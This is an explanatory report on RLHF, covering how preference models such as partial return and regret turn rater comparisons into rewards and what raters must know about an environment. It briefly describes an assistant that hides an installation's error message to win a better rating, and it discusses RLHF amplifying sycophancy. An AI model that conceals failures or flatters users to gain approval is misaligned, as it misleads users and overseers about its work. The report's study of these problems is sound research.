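# What raters must know about an environment to give meaningful comparisons

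## What does a comparison tell a learning algorithm, and what does it assume of the rater?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People look at two pieces of the system's behaviour and say which is better. An algorithm infers a scoring rule from many of these answers, then trains the system to score well. The method became famous with ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. When a computer can check an answer, developers also train on the result. They use comparisons for qualities that no program can check, such as style.

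The literature has several names for the people who make comparisons, including labeler, annotator and evaluator; this report calls them raters. A rater's answer records only which of two options they chose, without a reason. To infer a goal from such answers, the algorithm needs an assumption about how raters choose, and the usual assumptions require raters to know a good deal.

### A journey across a tiled floor

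A delivery robot moves on a floor of square tiles, with a door four tiles to the east and nothing in the way. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, in this case the tile the robot stands on. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as step north, south, east or west. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each possible next state when the robot takes an action. A step east always moves the robot one tile east on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it might do so nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

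The *reward function* scores each step by how well it serves the rater's goal. Suppose the rater wants the robot to reach the door soon, so each step earns a reward of −1 until the robot arrives. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the journey. Four steps straight east give a return of −4. A robot that first steps one tile west needs six steps, for a return of −6. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, such as "always step east". The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected return any policy can get from that state. On the dry floor, the optimal value is −4 at the start and −1 on the tile beside the door. On the wet floor, each tile takes 10/9 steps on average, so the optimal value at the start drops to about −4.4.

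Raters usually see *segments* of a journey, each a sequence of states and actions, rather than the whole journey. A segment's *partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside it. For example, any two consecutive steps the robot takes, up to and including the one that reaches the door, have a partial return of −2. The reward function may exist only as the rater's feeling about what is good, and the learning algorithm has no access to it.

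### From answers to a reward function

People are not perfectly consistent, so the algorithm needs a rule that allows for some wrong answers. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score1 − score2)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If the rater compares the two whole journeys above and the score is the return, the difference is −4 − (−6) = 2, and the probability of preferring the straight journey is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A difference of 5 would make it 0.993. Only the difference matters, so returns of −104 and −106 would also give 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Some versions of the rule multiply the difference by a number that represents how sharply the rater discriminates,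 but doubling that number has the same effect as doubling every reward, so many papers leave it out.

The learning algorithm works backward from answers to scores. Suppose raters preferred the straight journey in 88 of 100 comparisons. Maximum likelihood picks the gap between the two scores that makes this result most probable, which here is almost exactly 2. A gap of 2 makes the result about 760 times as probable as a gap of 1 would, and about 64 times as probable as a gap of 3. Since the journeys differ by two steps, the algorithm's estimate is that each extra step lowers the score by about 1.

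In practice, the reward function is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make the whole set of recorded answers as probable as possible. Because every comparison affects the same parameters, evidence about one pair of segments also helps estimate the reward for segments that no rater saw. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for a policy with a high return under the learned reward. The usual setup for a language model is simpler, with the prompt as the state, a whole reply as one action, and a single score from the network for each reply.

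When the assumptions hold, the full set of choice probabilities is in principle enough to identify the best policy. Under the rule, each difference in return corresponds to exactly one probability, so the probabilities determine the return of every course of behaviour up to a constant, and adding a constant to all the returns never changes which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this result, crediting Joar Skalse and colleagues, and then examines how it changes when the rater sees only part of what happened.

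### The backflip

Comparisons are an alternative to showing a robot what to do or writing its reward function by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. A robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's is hard for a person to operate, and a hand-written formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. Lambert gives much the same reason for using comparisons with language models, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

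Their best-known demonstration was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper began by moving at random. The software cut its movements into clips of one or two seconds and showed a person the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differed most. The person could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the software discarded the pair. Meanwhile, the software kept refitting the networks, and Hopper kept practising against the current reward estimate. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could repeatedly flip and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated experience meanwhile, and that the researchers spent two hours writing their own reward formula, which produced a less elegant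 flip.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. They also assumed that a tenth of all answers were random. Without that assumption, a rater facing a reward difference of 10 would err only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and real people press the wrong button more often than that.

The backflip was also a favorable case, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, knew what they wanted, and could see everything that matters about a flip in a clip of a second or two. In the video game Qbert, where contractors gave the feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game were confusing to judge. Raters also have to keep giving comparisons. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that when feedback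 stopped early in training, an agent playing Pong settled into batting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. The reward network made poor predictions in situations no rater had judged.

### The score is an assumption about the rater

The rule needs a score for each segment, and the data don't determine what that score should be. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the fitting procedure is "under-specified" until someone specifies a *preference model*, an account of how a reward function turns into choice probabilities. Christiano and colleagues used partial return as the score, and most later work followed them. This choice assumes that raters add up what is good and bad inside the segment and ignore the rest.

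The tiled floor shows how the claim can fail. If the robot starts two tiles from the door, two steps towards it and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will choose each equally often. Most people would surely pick the steps towards the door. An algorithm that assumes partial return can then explain their answers only by giving some steps a higher reward than others, although the rater's actual goal gives every step a reward of −1. Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead compare segments by regret, the expected return that a segment loses compared with acting optimally. Whichever model is more accurate, a rater can answer sensibly and the algorithm can still infer the wrong goal, because it assumes the rater was comparing a different quantity.

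*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a related problem caused by hard comparisons. If raters split 55 to 45 over two long pieces of code, the fitted gap is 0.20. The gap would be the same whether the two were almost equally good or one contained a serious fault that most raters had no time to find.

Researchers know that the rule is a simplification. Lang and colleagues call its model of the rater "false in practice" but use it anyway, reasoning that real raters will probably cause problems at least as bad. It matters more how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) points out that nobody will ever have a perfect model of a human, so the approach would be in trouble if small errors in the model could cause catastrophic errors in the reward. The paper's more hopeful finding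 is that, under certain assumptions, a more accurate model of the human reliably gives a more accurate reward.

### Errors that wash out and errors that do not

Even if the raters comparing the two journeys follow the rule exactly, a hundred comparisons will not always split 88 to 12, so the estimated gap will usually fall between 1.4 and 2.6. With 10,000 comparisons it will usually fall between 1.94 and 2.06, because individual raters' slips are independent and average out with more data.

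If every rater has the same misprinted map, on which the wandering journey looks like the short one and the straight journey like the long one, they prefer the wandering journey 88 times in 100. The estimated gap is about −2, give or take 0.6, after 100 comparisons, and about −2, give or take 0.06, after 10,000. The extra comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error caused by the misprint. Checking the raters against each other wouldn't reveal the error either, because they agree as well as raters with a correct map.

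(Pure carelessness falls somewhere in between. If a tenth of the answers are coin flips, the split drifts from 88 to about 84 and the estimated gap shrinks to about 1.7 however much data comes in, unless the algorithm allows for the coin flips as Christiano and colleagues' did. But the straight journey still comes out ahead.)

An error can persist in the fitted reward even if only some raters make it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a case where a fifth of the answers come from raters under strain, who favour a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points more than they otherwise would. Overall preference for that kind of reply rises by 3 points, say from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to about 0.12. The values are illustrative, and the paper presents the effect of strain as a hypothesis to test, but the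 arithmetic holds for any shared error. Later training can enlarge the result. RLHF usually penalises straying far from the starting model, and with a penalty weight of 0.1, their formula implies that a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by about 3.3.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this route for one bias, a preference for replies that agree with the user. If raters have this preference, it can become part of the learned reward. Whether training then produces more agreement depends on whether agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones.

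Adding more raters does little to reduce a bias they share. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates the effect of averaging scores from twelve judges whose training is so similar that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The panel therefore looks much more reliable than a single judge but is nearly as biased.

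### What a rater might not know

Raters can share errors because of fatigue or taste, but ignorance is an especially regular cause, because people who lack the same fact tend to err in the same direction. Which facts matter depends on how the rater scores a segment. A rater who only adds up the rewards inside the segment needs to know what happened in it, while one who also considers where the segment leads needs to know more.

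Even knowing what happened can be hard for a rater. A householder comparing two plumbers sees two dry floors, but cannot see that one plumber left a bad joint behind the wall. Lang and colleagues give a software example in which an assistant hides the error message from a failed installation, and the user thinks better of the assistant because no error appears.

A rater can also see everything and still be mistaken about how the environment responds. For example, someone who has never driven on ice might watch two cars approach an icy bend and prefer the driver who brakes hard in the middle of it. This rater sees what the driver does but expects the wrong consequences because they misunderstand the dynamics.

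The rater may also need to know what else the agent could have done and how good the best course was. A visitor who takes a forty-minute taxi ride across an unfamiliar city knows how long it took and may understand traffic perfectly well, but doesn't know whether a good driver would have needed only twenty minutes. Anybody can count off the optimal value on the tiled floor, but very few people can work it out for a chess position.

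Finally, a rater may not know what the trained agent will do next. A parent choosing a route to school for a child who has just learned to cycle has the same problem. The short route crosses a busy junction, and the long one avoids it. The short route is better for a competent cyclist, so the right choice depends on how well this child will handle the junction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a rater compares a clip of a car taking a quick road along a cliff edge with a clip of it taking a longer road well away from the edge. Preferring the cliff road makes sense if the trained car will drive as well as the one in the clip, but if it will drive slightly worse, that preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

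## Must the rater know the best result that was possible?

If two segments of an agent's behaviour start in the same state, the rater can usually compare them without knowing the best possible result. If they start in different states, and the algorithm treats the rater's answer as a judgment of how well the agent acted, the rater needs to know what was achievable from each start. Similarly, a taxi passenger can tell which of two rides from the same hotel to the same station was better without knowing how fast a good driver could make the trip. It is harder to say whether the driver from the hotel did better than a driver from the airport, because the best possible times differ.

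### Two segments that tie

The robot is again on the dry tiled floor, where each step earns a reward of −1 until it reaches the door. In segment C, the robot starts ten steps from the door and moves two steps closer. In segment D, it starts three steps from the door and moves two steps farther away.

| | Segment C | Segment D |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value at the start | −10 | −3 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
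| Optimal value at the end | −8 | −5 |
| Partial return plus optimal value at the end | −10 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The two segments have the same partial return. Adding the value of what is still to come favours D by 3 points, so the standard rule gives a probability of 0.95 that the rater prefers D. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) calls this sum the "bootstrapped return" when the future value is the rater's own estimate. Both of the robot's steps in D went the wrong way, and D comes out ahead only because the robot started so close to the door.

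Regret corrects for the head start. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

where V\* stands for the optimal value of a state. For C this gives −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and for D it gives −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The regret model puts these numbers into the standard rule with the sign reversed, since less regret is better, and predicts that raters choose C with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. To follow it, a rater has to know that a good robot could have reached the door in ten steps from one start and in three from the other.

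Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example. One car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. Another is about to crash when its segment starts, and escapes with a scrape. Partial return ranks the first car higher because the scrape is penalised and the coming crash has not been penalised yet. Regret ranks the second car higher, as most people presumably would.

### Building regret from single steps

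The regret of one step is the optimal value before it, minus the sum of the step's reward and the optimal value after it. D's first step takes the robot from three steps away to four, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2. The second takes it from four to five, and its regret is also 2. When the two regrets are added, the optimal value at the middle tile cancels, so the formula for a whole segment contains only the optimal values at its two end points and the rewards between them.

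Chance complicates this. On the wet floor, a step towards the door fails one time in ten, so the optimal value on the tile beside the door is about −1.11. If the robot steps towards the door and gets there, the formula gives a regret of −0.11. If it slips and stays where it was, the formula gives 1. The robot made the same correct choice both times. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the outcome that happened with the average over outcomes. They write Q\*(state, action) for the expected return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and define

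regret = the sum, over the steps of the segment, of V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action)

Under this version, stepping towards the door has zero regret whether or not the robot slips, so a rater who follows it ignores luck. Reinforcement learning researchers call the negative of this regret, Q\* − V\*, the *advantage* of an action. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. On the dry floor, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

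### When the starting point drops out

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two regrets. If both segments start in the same state, V\*(start) appears in both regrets and cancels. Suppose two robots both start three steps from the door, and the first moves two steps closer while the second moves two steps farther away. Partial return plus future value is −3 for the first and −7 for the second, a difference of 4. Their regrets are 0 and 4, which also differ by 4. A rater who did not know how quickly the robots could have reached the door from the start would therefore give the same answer as one who did.

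That rater still has to judge how good the two end points are. If both segments also finish the task, the value at the end is zero because nothing follows, and only the partial returns remain. Knox and colleagues note that in that case, if the segments share a start and outcomes are certain, the regret model and the partial-return model make identical predictions. When outcomes are uncertain, the start value still cancels, but a segment of several steps may pass through later states whose best achievable results also matter.

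### Replies to one prompt, and pieces of long tasks

In chatbot training, raters usually don't need to know how good the best possible reply would have been, because they compare two complete replies to the same prompt. These are one-step segments with the same start, so V\* cancels completely, even when chance is involved. Similarly, someone marking two flawed essays on the same question can say which is better without having read an excellent one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that single-step training effectively removes the differences between preference models.

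After the cancellation, the remaining term is Q\*, the value of the reply together with the conversation that follows it. A clarifying question, for example, may be valuable mainly for the answer it makes possible. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) question the standard account of chatbot training, in which raters compare the immediate reward of each reply. Training then pushes the model towards the reply with the highest immediate reward, as if no conversation followed. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and this account sets it to zero. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has explained why a chatbot that holds long conversations should treat each reply this way.

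They suggest instead that raters compare replies by regret. The network's score for a reply then approximates its advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. Picking the reply with the highest advantage is the right policy whatever the discount factor. The code is the same in both accounts, and only the explanation of why it works differs. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) proposed that this match between raters and algorithm is why the method does so well.

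The regret explanation is attractive, but comparisons of two replies to one prompt can't fully test it. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the best achievable result is the same for each and cancels out. A rater who compares regrets therefore gives the same answers as one who asks which reply will lead to the better conversation. The choice of model starts to matter when a segment contains several replies. Knox points out that with a discount factor of zero, the partial-return model ignores everything after the first reply, which makes no sense if the rater has read them all.

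When agents work for hours on one task, raters again have to account for different starting points. Suppose a rater compares two excerpts from a coding agent's work. In one, the agent takes over a program that crashes on launch and gets it running, but leaves several faults. In the other, it takes over a program with a single small fault and introduces a second. The second program ends up in better shape, but the agent did better work on the first. To judge how much better, the rater would have to know what a competent agent could have achieved from each starting point in the same time. Few raters will know that about a program they have never worked on.

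One remedy is to run the agent twice from the same saved point, so that both excerpts share a start, but this isn't possible in every environment. Another is to compare complete attempts at the same task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs in its experiments because labels computed from the partial returns of segments do not match human judgements. However, long runs take raters longer to judge, and it is hard to tell from a single answer which of the many steps made the difference.

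### What a complete set of comparisons would reveal

Suppose a rater compared every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, each infinitely many times. A preference model is *identifiable* if the answers would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the rater's own. Knox and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that the regret model is identifiable.

The proof uses the fact that regret is never negative and that a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The raters' answers rank all the segments, so the top-ranked segments must be those with zero regret. Together, these segments contain every optimal action in every state, which gives the full set of optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the same segments at the top, so it leads to the same behaviour. The proof requires only that raters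 choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, so it covers both raters who never err and raters who often do.

The theorem assumes that raters base their comparisons on the true regrets. Raters need to know much less to compare by partial return, but partial return isn't identifiable in general, and Knox and colleagues describe three settings where identifiability fails.

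Comparisons by partial return can fail to identify the best policy, for example when raters make no errors. Imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. A perfectly consistent rater who looks only at partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these rankings don't reveal which policy is best. A rater who compares by regret would favour the gamble, win or lose, when the prize is 11, and the safe option when it is 9.

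The same thing can happen even when chance plays no part. Suppose a robot can leave a room by one jump with a penalty of 10 or by two walking steps with equal penalties, and raters see one action at a time. They prefer a walking step to the jump whether the penalty per step is 4 or 6. But walking out is better than jumping only in the first case, where the total penalty is 8 rather than 12. Occasional rater errors would help distinguish the cases, because the error rate shows how much the penalties for a step and the jump differ. Knox and colleagues regard relying on errors as an "undesirable crutch", since it works only if human error has exactly the form the model assumes.

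Tasks that vary in length create a different problem, which rater errors don't solve. If we add 2 to the reward of every step on the tiled floor, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Any two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so neither the difference between them nor the predicted answers change. But a robot that earns +1 per step will never go through the door, because arriving ends the rewards. Partial-return comparisons between segments of equal length therefore can't distinguish a goal of arriving quickly from a goal of never arriving. Regret comparisons can, because the extra 2 points per step change which actions are optimal.

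In the last setting, each segment is a single step, as is usual in chatbot training. Each segment then has only one reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect the rater's answers and can't be inferred from them. But the best policy often depends on the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count.

The models differ less when data is limited. Knox and colleagues generated 100 small grid worlds and had each model learn from simulated answers it had produced itself. With 30 comparisons per world, both models led to a near-optimal policy in 66 worlds, only the regret model did in 17, only the partial-return model did in 7, and neither did in 10.

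### Fifty people and a delivery van

The same researchers then tested which model describes real people. They built a game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the game. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock costs another 1. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, read instructions that gave these amounts in dollars. They practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, then played twice on the map used in the study. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They could choose either segment, call the two the same, or say they couldn't tell.

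The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension test, and another 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep rather than not hit one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons.

Knox and colleagues measured fit by the average loss on answers they held back from the fitting. The loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Guessing 50–50 gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses roughly correspond to giving each actual answer a probability of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56, so even the better model left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The researchers also deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be narrower on a random set of pairs.

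The researchers also fitted a more flexible model, which bears directly on whether raters use the best achievable result. It could give any weight to each of the three parts of regret: the value at the start, the partial return and the value at the end. If people compared by regret, the three weights would be equal in size, with the first negative. If they compared by partial return, the start and end weights would be zero. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weight was −0.53 for the start value, about half the size expected under regret, and 0.94 for the end value, nearly the full size.

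The fitted weights still favour segment C over segment D, but with a probability of only about 0.57. Giving the start its full weight would raise that to about 0.8. The study can't show why people discounted the start. They may not have known how well a van could do from there, or they may have known and cared less about it. Giving them that information would help only in the first case, so the second would need a different remedy.

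The researchers cared more about the learned policies than the fit. They trained reward functions on subsets of the human answers, found the best policy under each, and scored it on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to a policy above 0.9. With about 18 to 90, the regret model reached that level more often. They also tried a model that adds the value at the end to partial return but leaves out the value at the start. The regret model did as well or better at every amount of data, so including the value at the start didn't hurt, even though people underweight it.

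The partial-return model did this well only with additional data. In the first round of data collection, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. The researchers then collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return result. The improvement came from segments in which the game ended early, because these fix the otherwise arbitrary constant in the reward. When the researchers removed only those segments, the score fell back to −12.7.

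### Raters who do not know the best course

The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true when raters have less expertise. With this in mind, they designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most cells. Even so, the regret model predicted raters' answers better than partial return did.

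But these raters were well informed. The researchers had told them every reward, taught them every rule and let them practise on the same map they would judge, then excluded nearly two thirds of them, mostly for misunderstanding the task. The study supports the regret model for people who know the goal and the rules but can't always compute the best route. It offers little evidence about people who have no idea what is possible, because the screening removed many of the participants most like them.

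A change to segment D shows how that kind of ignorance can affect a comparison. Suppose the floor forms a loop, with the door three steps away through a side passage and seven steps away the other way. The robot takes two steps along the longer route, leaving the door five steps away in either direction. Its regret is still 4. A rater who has never noticed the passage thinks the best possible result from the start was −7, and calculates a regret of −7 − (−2 − 5) = 0. For this rater, D now ties with C, whereas an informed rater would choose C 98 times in 100.

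If the learning algorithm has a correct map that includes the passage, it can only account for the rater judging the long way round flawless by inferring that the rater dislikes the passage enough to take at least four extra steps to avoid it. A robot trained on that reward gains nothing by using the passage from that tile, although the rater would have been very pleased to see it do so. As with the misprinted map, more answers from raters with the same gap in knowledge wouldn't correct this.

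Assuming that raters compare by regret when they don't can also do more harm than the opposite mistake. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, learning worked better when it assumed partial return and the answers were generated from regret than when it assumed regret and the answers were generated from partial return. They suspect that the regret model is more sensitive to raters who depart from it. They don't find this worrying, since real people don't seem to compare by partial return. The sensitivity matters more for raters who try to judge regret and get it wrong, which those simulations didn't cover.

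Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) go further in *SP3O* and argue that a person who doesn't know the optimal policy can't meaningfully estimate regret. In their model, the rater adds the rewards in the segment to a guess about how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. A rater watching D might expect the robot to keep walking away from the door, and would choose C without knowing what the best robot could have done. A rater who expected it to turn round at once would choose D.

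Their algorithm offers an alternative to teaching raters what was possible. It trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward network, and can use segments with different starts. They prove that if the rater's estimates are accurate and the segments come from the current policy, such comparisons push training in the right direction on average. A head start like the one in D makes individual comparisons misleading, but it cancels out over many pairs because it doesn't depend on what the robot does next.

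The algorithm needs a lot of feedback, though, because it has to recover the size of each difference as well as its direction. In the robot experiments, it asked a simulated rater about each pair 50 times. That rater had access to the rewards that each run went on to collect, so it never had to guess them. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, a classifier compared single sentences, often from replies to different prompts, and preferred the less toxic one. This comparison didn't require knowing what else the model could have written. None of the experiments used human raters.

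Assmus and colleagues also show how longer segments reduce the need for guesswork. One part of their error bound comes from the rater's mistaken guess about the future, and it shrinks as the segment grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, that guess keeps 96 percent of its weight after a five-step segment and 61 percent after a fifty-step one. The other part grows with segment length because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the viewing time allowed.

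### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people compare by something closer to regret, the many algorithms that assume partial return have used the wrong model of their raters for years. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues ask why these algorithms work anyway.

Both models add up one number per step and compare the totals. The fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best explain the raters' answers. If raters compare by regret, those numbers are advantages, even if a programmer calls them rewards. On the dry floor, the algorithm would learn a score of 0 for every step towards the door and −2 for every step away, although the rater's real goal gives −1 to both.

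These scores describe the goal wrongly, but they lead to exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so a robot gets the highest possible total, zero, only by taking an optimal action every time. The scores also make training faster, because each one shows at once whether a step was good, whereas a robot that gets −1 for every step has to discover which steps lead to the door. In simulations on 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from advantages, both exact and estimated, than from the true reward. Strictly, they didn't need to learn at all, because picking the action with the highest score in each state is already optimal, and Knox and colleagues recommend doing that.

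The same arbitrary constant makes estimated advantages risky. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every score, so that a step towards the door scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. These scores fit the rater's answers equally well. But a robot that maximises its total score will now step away and back forever, gaining 1 each time, and never enter the door. A robot that simply picks the highest-scoring action will still walk straight to the door, since adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

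Knox and colleagues predicted that this kind of loop would decide which of the two methods did better. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent that maximises the total avoids finishing, which is harmful when finishing is the goal. If they add up to less than zero around every loop, the agent hurries to finish, which is harmful when the best policy is to carry on. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and 73 of those differences matched the prediction. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero there, moves the scores only part of the way to their proper level, and some arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

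Learning advantages instead of rewards also causes a problem if the environment changes. Suppose someone builds a wall across the robot's path. A true reward of −1 per step remains correct, and with further training the robot would learn to go round. But the learned advantages are for the floor without the wall. A step towards the door still scores 0, even on the tile where the wall stops the robot from moving, so a robot that maximises these scores will keep pushing against the wall rather than take a detour, which would include steps that score −2.

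## What if the rater is wrong about how the environment works?

A rater who is wrong about the dynamics may prefer the worse segment, and an algorithm that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct may then infer the wrong goal. Some algorithms avoid this by estimating the rater's beliefs and goal separately, but this works only if raters form their judgements in a particular way.

### A shortcut that does not exist

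Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* illustrates the problem with a robot, a treasure and a rater who may think that the edges of the map join up, as they do in some old video games. A row of six cells is enough to show the problem. The robot is in cell 2, the treasure is in cell 6, and each step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward. In segment A, the robot takes one step left. In segment B, it takes two steps right.

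| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Steps still to go if the row wraps around | 1 | 2 |
| Steps still to go if it does not | 5 | 2 |
| Total if the row wraps around | −2 | −4 |
| Total if it does not | −6 | −4 |

There is a wall at each end. Two raters both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. The rater who knows about the walls prefers B with a probability of 0.88, but the rater who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right prefers A with the same probability.

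Suppose the learning algorithm uses a correct map and assumes that the rater does too. On that map, A should be 2 points behind, but the mistaken rater's answers put it 2 points ahead. The algorithm can match those answers only by adding 4 points of nonexistent reward somewhere on the left.

A robot that acts on such a rater's judgements can get stuck. If the rater judges actions by regret and thinks the row wraps around, they will give stepping left from cell 1 a regret of 0, because they expect it to lead straight to the treasure, and stepping right a regret of 2. If the algorithm learns these judgements as scores, the robot walks to cell 1 and pushes against the wall for ever, because any other behaviour loses points.

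Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether real people's feedback depends on their beliefs about an environment's dynamics. They asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help plan a route past cliff edges for a cartoon elf who wants a cookie. They told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and the rest that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out whether she slipped. The instructions changed how likely participants thought a slip was, and that belief affected which of two plans they preferred, how they corrected a plan, and where they placed obstacles to make the elf replan. The same pattern appeared whether the pictures showed grass or ice.

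The experiment shows that people with the same goal can give different comparisons if they hold different beliefs about how the environment works. Because participants were given those beliefs, it doesn't show how often raters hold false beliefs in ordinary work.

### A model with room for the mistake

Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

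Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the number of steps in the segment, and s_T is the state where it ends. V is the rater's estimate of the return still to come, and it can be badly wrong. The totals in the table are bootstrapped returns under two different beliefs. The algorithm puts the difference between two such totals into the standard rule and fits r and V together. It then discards V and plans with r and its own map.

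The algorithm can't tell from the comparison of A with B whether the rater likes the left end or just expects a shortcut there. Suppose the rater also compares two loops that start and finish in cell 2, one through cell 1 and the other through cell 3. Both take two steps and end in the same cell, so V is the same for both, whatever the rater believes. A rater who only wants the treasure will split evenly between them, while one who got 4 points for visiting cell 1 would choose the left loop 98 times in 100. An even split therefore rules out the extra reward. The algorithm can then explain the preference for A only if V is 1 point higher in cell 1 than in cell 4. This matches the mistaken rater's belief that the treasure is one step from cell 1 and two steps from cell 4.

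The Alignment Theorem generalises this argument. It concerns *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless courses of behaviour, and assumes two axioms. Below, ≽ means "the rater likes this at least as much as".

*Axiom 1 (reward representation).* There is a reward function r such that, for any lotteries ℓ and ℓ′, the rater weakly prefers ℓ to ℓ′ (ℓ ≽ ℓ′) if and only if the limit of v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′) is at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1, where v is the expected discounted return under r.

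*Axiom 2 (alignment).* The rater imagines that some policy π and some dynamics P will generate the future, and compares segments by comparing the futures they imagine. Let L(h) be the lottery that begins with segment h and continues under π and P. Then h ≽ h′ if and only if L(h) ≽ L(h′).

*Alignment Theorem.* If both axioms hold, then:

1. There is a pair (r, V) for which h ≽ h′ if and only if the bootstrapped return of h is at least that of h′.
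2. In any pair (r, V) that reproduces all the rater's preferences between segments in this way, r also expresses the rater's preferences between lotteries.

The second part means that r captures the rater's real goal, and neither axiom requires P to be true. The proof compares segments that end in the same state, as the two loops do. V cancels in those comparisons, and they determine r up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. False beliefs about the future can change only comparisons between segments with different endings, so they affect only V. The constant is harmless here because every course of behaviour continues forever and gains equally from it. In tasks that end, an added constant can change the best policy, as it did on the tiled floor.

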